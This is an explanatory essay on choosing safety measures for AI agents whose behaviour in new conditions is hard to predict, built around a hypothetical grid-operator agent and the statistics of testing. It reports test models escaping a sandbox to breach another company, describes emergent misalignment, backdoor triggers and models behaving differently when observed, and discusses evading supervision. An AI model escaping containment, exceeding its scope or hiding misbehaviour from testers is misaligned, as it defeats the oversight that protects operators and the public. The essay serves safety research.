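# Choosing safety measures for AI systems whose behaviour in new situations cannot be predicted

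## The decision and the four approaches

A safety measure is anything people do to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe, such as testing the system before release or restricting what it may connect to. Developers, and the regulators who must approve or refuse the system, have to choose most of these measures before they know how it will act in *novel conditions*. These are inputs, tools, surroundings or tasks that differ from those in which the developers trained and tested the system. The options are to release the system, release it with restrictions, or hold it back.

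The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 people from universities, AI companies and governments, repeats a dilemma from the earlier International AI Safety Report. Measures taken early against a new risk may turn out to be unnecessary or useless, but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to act.

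Two of the largest developers faced this decision in the autumn of 2026. In September, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorization. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that training would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards.

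On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay about the company's delays. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him on two of them. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and it had limited internal use of one model during testing. Press accounts differ about a further delay of at least six weeks. Johnson describes a later public release, whereas Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model, the first stage of training, from November to January. Amodei called the delays to release and internal use costly, and he allowed for a longer wait if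 the company was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

An ordinary program follows rules that a person wrote. In a relay that protects a power line, for example, the programmer writes that the breaker opens if the current stays above a certain value for a certain time. An engineer can read the code to find out what the relay will do at a current it has never carried. Large programs do surprise the people who wrote them, but people can still find the rule behind the behaviour in the code.

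A neural network is a very large formula with no such line of code. It contains adjustable numbers (its parameters), which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and most AI agents, learn to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model gives each token a probability that depends on all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities, and training adjusts the parameters to make the text in a huge collection as probable as possible. Developers then train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, and on people's judgements of which responses are better.

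Developers choose the examples and the score, but nobody writes the rule that the finished model follows. That rule is determined by the parameters that training produces. Developers can print out every parameter and still be unable to say what the model will do with an input unlike the examples. Interpretability researchers try to work out the rule from the parameters, but when the *Singapore Consensus* appeared, finding flaws better this way than by testing from outside was still a research goal.

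Rojas and colleagues write that a model that has learned patterns in text has no built-in mechanism for obeying Kirchhoff's laws (the rules for currents and voltages in a circuit). It also writes a wrong number as fluently as a right one, which is a problem for engineers. This is only one of several senses in which a system's behaviour can be unpredictable.

### Four ways to make a system safer

The most familiar approach is testing. People choose inputs, run the system on them and judge whether the results are acceptable. Some testers use fixed sets of questions, while others, called red-teamers, look for inputs that make the system misbehave. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that this work finds concrete failures, which developers can repair or treat as a reason to stop, but that red-teamers can miss serious ones. Testing requires people to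 think of the situations that matter, or to build a tool that generates them, and to recognise a bad result.

Developers can also learn from staged use. They release the system to a few users, or for a restricted job, watch for problems, fix them and widen the release only if the results are acceptable. The *Singapore Consensus* compares field tests of AI to drug trials, which also start small and controlled and then expand. Staged use takes time and requires people who watch closely and have the authority to withdraw the system. It makes sense only where early failures would be tolerable. Gangwar reports that Anthropic is introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones, but such a wait helps only if someone examines the model during that time.

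Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a description of a system satisfies a *specification*, the exact statement of acceptable behaviour that people prove or test a system against. The description must itself be mathematical, and the proof holds in every case it covers, including cases that nobody has tried. The *Singapore Consensus* puts the strength of the result at 100 per cent "given specified assumptions". People have to write the specification, justify the assumptions and, where the property concerns effects on the world, describe the relevant part of the world mathematically as well. Dalrymple and colleagues combine such a description with a specification and a verifier in their "guaranteed safe AI". They concede that strong guarantees currently take highly specialised labour, even for fairly simple properties of ordinary software.

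An *enforced limit* is a restriction that something outside the AI system applies, and it holds whatever the system outputs. For example, an agent with no route into the control room's network cannot send commands there. People can use such a limit without predicting or even understanding the system, but they have to find and close every route by which it could do damage, and they give up any useful work that the limit rules out. They also have to make sure that each route is really closed. CBS News reports that in the summer of 2026, two models under test at OpenAI broke out of an isolated environment that had looked like an enforced limit, gained internet access and breached another company, Hugging Face.

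### A grid operator with three jobs to fill

Suppose the operator of an electricity grid wants to use an AI agent, a system that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. The agent would propose generator settings, write control software, and deal with engineers and outside suppliers by email and on the web.

The operator is imaginary, but real ones are moving in this direction. Grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, according to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes utilities that use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance work, but says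 that uneven outputs, or outputs that nobody can audit, hold back wider use. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with partners in six other countries. It lists risks including process models that drift over time and the bypassing of safety processes.

For the generator settings, the operator can write down acceptable behaviour exactly. Engineers know the task as optimal power flow. In the definition that *VeraGrid-Agent* (2026) gives, one looks for the generator outputs and voltages that cost least while satisfying the equations of alternating-current power flow and the operating limits. Suppose the limits are these. The voltage V at every node of the network must stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value, the flow F on every line must not exceed the line's rating, and no generator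 may change its output P by more than an amount R from one interval to the next. In symbols:

0.95 ≤ V ≤ 1.05 (with V as a fraction of the nominal voltage)

F ≤ F_max

|P_next − P_now| ≤ R

A computer can check any proposed settings against the equations and these limits, no matter who or what proposed them. The tools for this are mature. *From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization* (2025) notes that existing solvers ensure that solutions satisfy the constraints and, for some problems, certify that a solution is the best possible.

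Rojas and colleagues base their whole design on this. The language model interprets the request and calls the tools, a trusted solver computes the numbers, and a verification gate checks them against physical and operating limits before they reach the operator. In their trial on charging electric cars, a language model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much energy demand unmet as the agent that called a solver. Another of their agents repairs violations of the limits after a contingency, such as the loss of a line. It fully repaired 17 of 39 cases and cut the total number of violations by 52.3 per cent. In the other 22 cases, the gate matters more than the agent's skill, because a workflow of this design returns a failure message instead of a number when a result fails the check and retries do not help.

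Even here, exactness has a limit, because the inequalities describe one operator's network and not how neighbouring operators will react. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a working grid and found that overall performance began to decline as more of the grid's operators gained AI. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to respond.

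Control software can be partly specified. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from the programming language C into Rust. The specification would require the new program to be equivalent to the old one and free of certain named classes of security flaw. They say equivalence is easy to define in some cases but harder in general, because the two programs may differ greatly in structure and the specification may leave things out. New software has no old program to compare against, but the operator's engineers could state exactly that the program must never order a generator past its limit R and must return a command within one second. It would be much harder to state what the program should do when two sensors disagree in a way the engineers have not thought of, and a program that meets the whole specification could still do the wrong thing in that case.

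It is hardly possible to write a specification for email and web work. Suppose the operator asks that the agent never send anything harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues consider almost the same request for a chatbot's advice, and point out that whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world and that people disagree about borderline cases. Asking only that the system avoid what it "believes" to be harmful does not help much, because that requires a reliable way of extracting its beliefs. On the grid, a maintenance contractor needs to know the date of a planned line outage, but the same information could help a saboteur. A harmful task may also be split into parts that are each innocent, a difficulty that the *Singapore Consensus* raises for frontier AI systems generally.

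The operator could instead use a more precise rule, such as no attachments to outside addresses. A filter can check this easily, but the rule blocks drawings that suppliers need and does not stop the same information from being sent in the body of a message. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have been related. In CBS News's account of her company's position, Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task runs into obstacles. It is hard to imagine a formula for how far an agent should go when a supplier does not reply.

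The operator will want to try the agent out before relying on it, whatever the job. A *probe* is a deliberate trial of a system, in a test or in limited use, to learn how it behaves. For the generator settings, a probe might be a simulated ice storm that takes out several lines at once, since RAND warns of erratic decisions in emergencies that the training data represent poorly. For the correspondence, it might be a message from an invented supplier asking for drawings of the network. Some probes put nothing at risk. For example, *Grid-Agent* (2025) presents a system that tries out its proposals in a sandbox, sealed off from the grid, and rolls changes back automatically.

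Other probes can hurt people, and so can ordinary use. *Reversible harm* is harm that people can stop and repair, with losses small enough that what they learn is worth it. An hour of needlessly expensive generation would usually be reversible, and so would a muddled email to a contractor. A wide blackout would not be, nor would an email that gives the network drawings to a stranger, because nobody can recall it. How easily the operator can write a specification is therefore a poor guide to how serious the harm could be. The operator can specify exactly what it wants from the generator settings, but a single missed violation there can damage equipment or cause a blackout.

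## Five ways behaviour can be unpredictable

If the grid operator's engineers say they cannot predict what the agent will do, they may mean any of five things. The agent may do something so rarely that nobody has seen it yet, or it may meet conditions unlike those in the tests. Its training may have had an effect that nobody expected. It may behave differently when people are watching. Finally, the engineers may be asking a question that no general procedure can answer. More testing helps a great deal with some of these and hardly at all with others, so it matters which one the engineers mean. A single failure can have more than one of these causes.

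### Behaviour too rare to have been seen

The simplest case is a behaviour that occurs under the tested conditions, but so rarely that testers are unlikely to see it. Suppose the agent sends one email in a million to the wrong supplier. A test with 10,000 emails would miss this error 99 times out of 100, but an agent that sends a million emails a year would make it about once a year. A behaviour belongs to this case if more trials of the same kind would eventually reveal it.

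*Probabilistic Methods*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists estimating such small probabilities as an open problem. It adds that rare misbehaviour need not be random. A system that aims to subvert human supervision might act harmfully only in the few cases where supervision is bound to fail.

### Conditions unlike the tested ones

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the mix of cases in a system's tests and the mix it handles in use. Suppose the operator tested the agent on data from before many of its customers bought solar panels. On sunny spring days, demand from the grid now falls sharply at noon, which rarely happened in the test data. The operator would learn little about such days from more trials on the old data. To find out whether shift is the problem, engineers can compare the inputs in use with those in the tests, then run the agent on a sample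 of the new ones. If it often fails on the new inputs but almost never on the old ones, the shift is causing the failures.

Some behaviour remains predictable even when conditions change. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) forecast whether a language model would answer a question correctly before the model had seen it. They wrote 18 rubrics that rate a question's demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, from 0 to 5 or more. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and ran 15 language models on the same questions. For each model, they trained a simple statistical predictor to estimate the chance of a correct answer from the ratings.

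They measured the forecasts by AUROC. This is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to one that it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and the actual success rates. These are the averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

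| What the predictor had to forecast | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from tasks in its training data | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Questions from tasks left out of its training data | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Questions from whole benchmarks left out of its training data | 0.75 | 0.04 |

The forecasts get worse as tasks become less familiar, but they remain much better than guessing. In the paper's 2025 preprint, the researchers attribute the decline mainly to training questions that cover too few combinations of demands. If they are right, broader data would recover some of the loss. The decline was larger for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, than for other models. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives an accuracy of about 88 per cent on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The closest figure in the paper seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on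 familiar tasks, but AUROC does not measure the share of forecasts that are correct.

A more important limit for safety is that these predictors forecast only whether a model will succeed at a task. Zhou and colleagues leave it to others to extend the scales to propensities, meaning what a model tends to do when it could do several things. An operator might use such a predictor to forecast whether the agent will solve the power-flow problem for an unfamiliar network, but it would not show whether the agent will send the network drawings to a stranger who asks for them. The 15 models are also older than those that developers were holding back in 2026, and most of the tasks were exam-like questions rather than work by agents.

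### Training that generalises in an unexpected way

A model generalises when training on some examples changes what it does on others. Developers rely on this, but the change can be one that nobody foresaw, even on ordinary inputs. The clearest example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit makes it behave harmfully in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the journal version of work they first released in February 2025.

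The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help without mentioning security, and the response was code with a security flaw and no comment. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new tasks. The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or malicious. Some recommended hiring a killer to deal with a tiresome husband, or asserted that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers after fine-tuning was about 50 per cent.

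Three controls help narrow down the cause. The researchers trained one set of models in nearly the same way on secure code, and another to comply with harmful requests. They trained a third set on the same insecure code, but in examples where the user explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. None showed similar misalignment. The third control is the most informative because the code was identical. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind the responses matters, not just their content.

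They write in the paper's supplement that, to their knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour. Intelligibberish's blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) reports second-hand that researchers surveyed AI safety experts before running experiments of this kind, and that the experts failed to predict the result.

Betley and colleagues describe a later explanation from another group, which looked inside such models and found a pattern of activity that it calls a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthens this pattern, which is then also active on unrelated inputs. The blog post reports that training might produce a generally harmful model because such a model fits the training examples better than a narrowly harmful one and is more stable. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, in experiments with artificial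 data, misalignment spread further from tasks that the model had previously learned well than from those it had learned poorly.

Some of the effect may be predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal activity on the evaluation questions before any narrow fine-tuning. From this activity they could partly predict how well aligned the model's answers to those questions would be after the fine-tuning. However, a developer can use this method only if they already know which questions to ask.

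Other work qualifies this finding. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it brittle. At first, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this apparent cure came from a difference in response length. When the researchers removed that difference, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles. In the original experiments, GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and the researchers counted anything below 30 as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that such a rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions. It compared eight behaviours separately and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently, and that a low rate could hide a large change in one behaviour. The original finding is still surprising, but the 20 per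 cent rate is not a fixed property of the model.

The test for unexpected generalisation is to ask the model the same ordinary questions before and after the training, and to ask them of a control model trained on harmless data. If only the first model's answers change, neither rarity nor new conditions can explain the change. Suppose the grid operator fine-tunes its agent on 20 years of its own control software, some of which has security holes. In one experiment that Betley and colleagues cite, the effect appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the examples were insecure. The share in the operator's old code is probably lower, but a test of coding skill alone would not show whether the agent's emails had changed.

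### Systems that react to being observed

Behaviour can also depend on signs that someone is testing or watching the system. For example, a model may recognise an evaluation from its wording, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and answer more carefully than it would in ordinary use. A learned association between exam-like prompts and careful answers would be enough to cause this, without any plan to deceive.

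Betley and colleagues produced models with a related pattern of behaviour. These models gave misaligned answers only if the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. A tester who did not know the word would have found nothing wrong, however many questions they asked. If the trigger were instead any sign of real use, such as a live connection to the control room, tests would be misleading because they lacked that sign.

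To detect whether an agent reacts to being tested, engineers have to keep the task the same and change only the signs that it is a test. They might give the agent the same supplier's request twice, first with an obviously invented company name and then with a realistic one. If its behaviour differs consistently, it is reacting to the test. Being tested is in a sense a change of conditions, but it is awkward to address because the usual remedy, running more tests, reproduces the signs the agent reacts to.

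### Questions that no general procedure can decide

The last kind of unpredictability comes from mathematics. Rice's theorem applies to any yes-or-no question about what a program does, such as whether it ever produces a forbidden output, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. The theorem proves that no procedure always finishes and gives the right answer for every program.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain the reason informally. Suppose somebody claims to have a perfect checker, V, which can take any program and determine whether all its outputs are acceptable. A programmer could then write a program M that works as follows:

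1. M runs V on M's own code.
2. If V's verdict is "acceptable", M produces an unacceptable output.
3. If V's verdict is "unacceptable", M produces only acceptable outputs.

V is wrong about M in either case, so there cannot be a perfect checker.

The argument shows only that no checker works for all programs. For each proposed checker, it constructs one program that the checker gets wrong, but a power grid doesn't have to run that program. Some particular programs can still be checked completely. For example, a few lines of code could receive a voltage setting x from the agent and pass on 0.95 if x is below 0.95, 1.05 if x is above 1.05, and x itself otherwise. The result lies between 0.95 and 1.05 in all three cases, which proves that the setting passed on is always in that range, however the agent arrived at x. The proof covers only the setting, not the voltages that result elsewhere in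 the network.

Melo and colleagues generalise this idea. People can build an unlimited number of systems with a proven property by starting from components that have it and combining them only by operations that preserve it. They can also put a filter after any model to replace every output that fails a check with a safe one. The check must be computable, which is fairly easy to achieve for generator limits but very hard for "harmful email". The model must also be guaranteed to stop and produce an output. An agent that keeps calling a model in a loop may never stop, so Melo and colleagues propose a counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps.

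Questions about the behaviour of a system that always stops and takes inputs of limited size are decidable in principle, because one can try every input. This is rarely practical. An input of only 100 bits has 2^100 possible values, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. When engineers cannot settle a question about such a system, the obstacle is the amount of computation required rather than undecidability. Undecidability can arise when the question covers every program in an unlimited class, rather than one specified system with a bounded running time.

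Some writers draw stronger conclusions. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, gathers arguments from several fields and concludes that the problem of controlling advanced AI has no solution, so people can hope for "Safer AI" but never completely safe AI. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive general AI infallibly, completely and tractably. He extends this to the class of all finite hardware configurations, which answers the objection that real computers have limited memory. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* goes further, inferring from undecidability that sufficiently powerful AI models will be irreducibly unpredictable.

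That last inference does not seem to hold for every property of such a model. The voltage limiter works with any model that returns a number, including one whose other behaviour nobody can predict. Gumbau Mezquita's result also allows for a checker that may answer "cannot tell". Such a checker is incomplete, but it can still be right whenever it gives a verdict. Yampolskiy concedes that people can fully verify a simple program, such as one that plays noughts and crosses. He deliberately studies the worst case, a superintelligence that improves itself, and it is not obvious how much of his argument applies to a system that a developer could release this year.

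He also quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky argues that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample would refute it. He distinguishes between proving from given axioms that something is impossible and feeling that one cannot see how to do it. Rice's theorem is such a proof, but it only rules out a universal checker. Melo and colleagues take the theorem as a reason to design systems for verification from the start, instead of training an arbitrary model and trying to verify it later.

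### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

People facing any of these problems face *risk* if they can list the possible outcomes and have good grounds for assigning them probabilities. They face *uncertainty* if they can list the outcomes but have no such grounds, and *ignorance* if they cannot list all the outcomes. *Deep uncertainty* covers cases in which the people deciding cannot agree on probabilities or cannot list the outcomes.

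The email to the wrong supplier is a case of risk, because the operator knows what the mistake is and can estimate its frequency from enough trials. The agent's performance on those sunny spring days is uncertain until there are data, although forecasts like those of Zhou and colleagues can turn some of this uncertainty into risk. If the agent behaves differently when observed, its failure rate in tests is a poor guide to its failure rate in use, so the operator still faces uncertainty even after extensive testing.

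Emergent misalignment is an example of ignorance ending. At the start of 2025, a developer who fine-tuned a model on flawed code would hardly have listed "recommends murder" as a possible side effect. It now belongs on the list, but its probability still varies widely with the model, the data and the form of the questions. Undecidability does not fit on this scale because it concerns what a procedure can work out, not how likely something is. A program's code can completely determine its behaviour even when a given checker cannot work out what that behaviour will be.

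The distinction between uncertainty and ignorance matters because a calculation of expected harm multiplies the harm of each outcome by its probability. Those probabilities are partly guesswork under uncertainty, while under ignorance the calculation omits the outcomes nobody has thought of, which may make the result look reassuring.

### What this means for the choice of measure

When a behaviour is merely rare and its harm is reversible, more probes and careful monitoring are worthwhile, because each trial is evidence about the next. If the harm is irreversible, as with a one-in-a-million blackout, the operator cannot wait for it to happen and needs an enforced limit that makes the bad output harmless.

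Changed conditions call for tests that resemble the intended use and for a staged release, so that the agent meets the new cases while it controls only a small part of the grid. The operator can also confine the agent to the range of conditions in which it was tested and have people take over outside it. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues suggest using a predictor to reject tasks that a model is likely to get wrong.

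If training can have unexpected effects, a developer should repeat the general safety tests after every round of fine-tuning, not only the tests of the skill being trained. Comparing the results with those of the earlier model takes little effort and would have revealed emergent misalignment. But this detects only behaviour that somebody thought to test, so developers also need limits that do not depend on a list of expected failures.

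That need is even greater if the system may behave differently when observed. Good test results are then weaker evidence of how it will behave in use, and so is a trial period without incidents if the system can distinguish the trial from full release. Withholding access to the control network protects the operator more than running another thousand test emails.

Undecidability should affect what people build more than how much they test. The operator can send every generator command through a small program its engineers can verify, and it can refuse to run an agent loop with no fixed end. It has no comparable option for the agent's correspondence, which lacks an exact specification.

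## What testing can and cannot show

Suppose the grid operator sends its agent 3,000 test emails from invented suppliers, and the agent handles them all properly. How much the operator can conclude depends on the number of tests and how closely they resemble the agent's real work.

### What a clean run of trials shows

Let p be the failure rate, meaning the chance that the agent mishandles a given email. It handles one email properly with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, it handles all n of them properly with probability (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make such a clean run unlikely. Statisticians often rule out any rate at which a clean run would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. The borderline rate is the solution of

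(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean trials, the operator can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The operator would need about 3 million clean trials to say with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million. The 95 per cent describes the method rather than this particular agent. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a 3,000-trial test would still come out clean about one time in twenty.

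An agent that sends a million emails a year with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would send 1,000 bad ones. Even a long clean record gives limited assurance about future trials. Suppose the operator initially treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 clean trials, the agent therefore has only about an even chance of getting through the next 3,000 without a failure.

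Both calculations rest on assumptions that are easily violated. If the 3,000 emails are variations on 30 templates, and the agent's response depends mostly on the template, the operator has run closer to 30 trials, and the bound is about 10 per cent. The calculations also assume that reviewers recognise every failure. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Carefully reviewing 3 million emails, at a minute each, would take one person about 25 years of full-time work.

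The agent must also stay the same throughout. If it fails once and the operator leaves it unchanged, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. If the developers retrain it instead, the earlier trials tested a different model, so strictly the count restarts at zero.

### Systems that must almost never fail

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied this arithmetic to software for jobs such as controlling aircraft and nuclear reactors. Such systems typically had to have a probability of failure between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion over a mission of one to ten hours.

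If a system's chance of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than 1 in a billion, it must run for an average of at least ten billion hours between failures. With ten copies of such a system on test, engineers would wait about 114,000 years on average to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. These figures apply when the failure rate is constant and the tests take place under actual operating conditions. They are also for tests that end at the first failure, which keeps the tests as short as possible but leaves a very uncertain estimate of the failure rate.

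Programs usually improve during testing as people find and repair faults, but reaching the target this way can take far too long. Butler and Finelli projected the improvement forward using data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But the later faults would cause failures so rarely that, at ten inputs per second, finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

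They did find that the expected test time drops to 1.3 years if a system makes only one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. They doubted that this would help with real-time systems, which decide often, and pointed out that checking each answer may take longer than producing it. The grid agent's generator settings are easier to test than most decisions, because a computer can check every answer and the operator can run many copies of the agent in simulation. With enough computers, the number of trials might stop being the main obstacle, but the operator would still have to show that its simulator behaves like the grid.

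Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that people who rely on software in the most critical roles usually lack a rigorous demonstration that it meets its numerical requirements. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that the immediate trigger for the 1993 paper was a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that software meets this requirement would take at least about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure.

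Self-driving cars are the best-known modern example. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), asked how many miles they would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article about their work, Kalra and Paddock used the binomial model behind the 3/n rule and a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do no worse than this. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years, and the testing itself could hurt people.

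Showing that a car is somewhat better than human drivers takes even more driving, because the test must then distinguish two similar rates. Kalra and Paddock estimate the driving required at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, which would take existing fleets tens or even hundreds of years. They conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

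The word "alone" is important. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher objects that nobody develops a car without taking many precautions, which support some confidence before it drives at all. It is more realistic to ask how much the miles add to that confidence. But the researcher still finds the simple calculation useful because it assumes ideal conditions, in which all the evidence is relevant. If a claim fails even under those conditions, it is certainly too optimistic.

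### Conditions that the tests leave out

So far the trials have come from the same mix of cases as real use. Now suppose that a share q of real use falls outside the conditions the operator tested. Within the tested conditions, the failure rate is at most p. Outside them, the trials provide no bound at all, so the only guaranteed figure is that the agent fails at most every time. The overall failure rate is therefore at most

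(1 − q) × p + q

Suppose that 1 per cent of the agent's work, or about four days a year, is novel in this sense. These might be the sunny spring days when demand falls sharply at noon. The table shows what further testing of the same kind would achieve.

| Clean trials in familiar conditions | Bound on failures in those conditions | Bound on failures in all use, if 1% is novel |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
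| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1.0001% |

The thousandfold increase in testing hardly changes the last column, and no amount of such testing can bring the bound below 1 per cent. The bound assumes the worst case, in which the agent fails on every unusual day. An agent that works well on ordinary days will probably do better than that, but the operator needs a reason other than the tests to believe so, such as a physical argument that the unusual days resemble the ordinary ones or a forecast that has held up on unfamiliar tasks.

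The operator can lower the bound itself only by making q smaller, either by testing the missing conditions or by keeping the agent out of them. Both require knowing what those conditions are, and the share q is hard to estimate. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation and others, lists weaknesses of testing that include test settings that may not be relevant to real use and a lack of adequate measures of coverage. Monitoring can show how often the inputs in use differ from those in the tests, but only in ways that someone has chosen to measure.

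### Forecasting from the most extreme results

The 3/n rule treats each trial as a pass or a fail. A language model offers more information, because its responses to the same input can vary. If the operator sends one request for the network drawings 1,000 times and the agent complies twice, that request has about a 0.2 per cent chance of succeeding. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the request's elicitation probability. They use the highest such probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger number of requests. The method works as follows:

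1. Measure the elicitation probability P of each of, say, 1,000 requests.
2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log P), which rises with P.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the requests scored at least as high as each.
4. Fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of that share.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in 100,000 and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast for the most dangerous of 100,000 requests.

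The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail takes one of three standard forms, one of which produces such a line. The researchers had reasons to expect that form here but relied on experiments to show that it fits.

The main experiment tested four of Anthropic's models on 100,000 generated requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, whereas a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores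 was too low 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

The method also worked on choices that were not about misuse. The researchers gave a model up to 90,000 sets of instructions and multiple-choice questions on topics such as seeking power. The forecast probability of the worst choice was off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where the small test had shown no bad choice, the error rose to 0.14, not much better than the simpler method's 0.18.

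Jones and colleagues acknowledge that ten scores are few and that chance differences between test sets affect the forecast. They also assume that the later requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and their largest deployments were only about a thousand times the size of the tests. The method cannot detect a hidden trigger word, like the one in the experiments of Betley and colleagues, if none of the test requests contains it, because the word then has no effect on the ten highest scores.

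### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Another approach is to estimate the small probability directly, using either a biased sample or the numbers inside the model. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) set up a benchmark for such methods, using three very small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight recipes for generating random text. The rare event was the model picking a particular token as the most likely next one. Wu and Hilton chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and found the true probabilities by running each model on more than 4 billion random inputs. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to find the event in most cases.

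The first kind of method is importance sampling. A search makes the inputs that seem more likely to produce the rare output more common, and the estimate corrects for this. If the search has made an input 1,000 times as common as in the original mix, a failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. The correction gives the right answer on average if the search can reach every input that causes the rare output.

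The second kind extrapolates from the model's internal activity. The more successful version records this activity just before the output for 65,536 random inputs and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial records, and counts how many would produce the rare token. This is valid only if the two parts are independent, but the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

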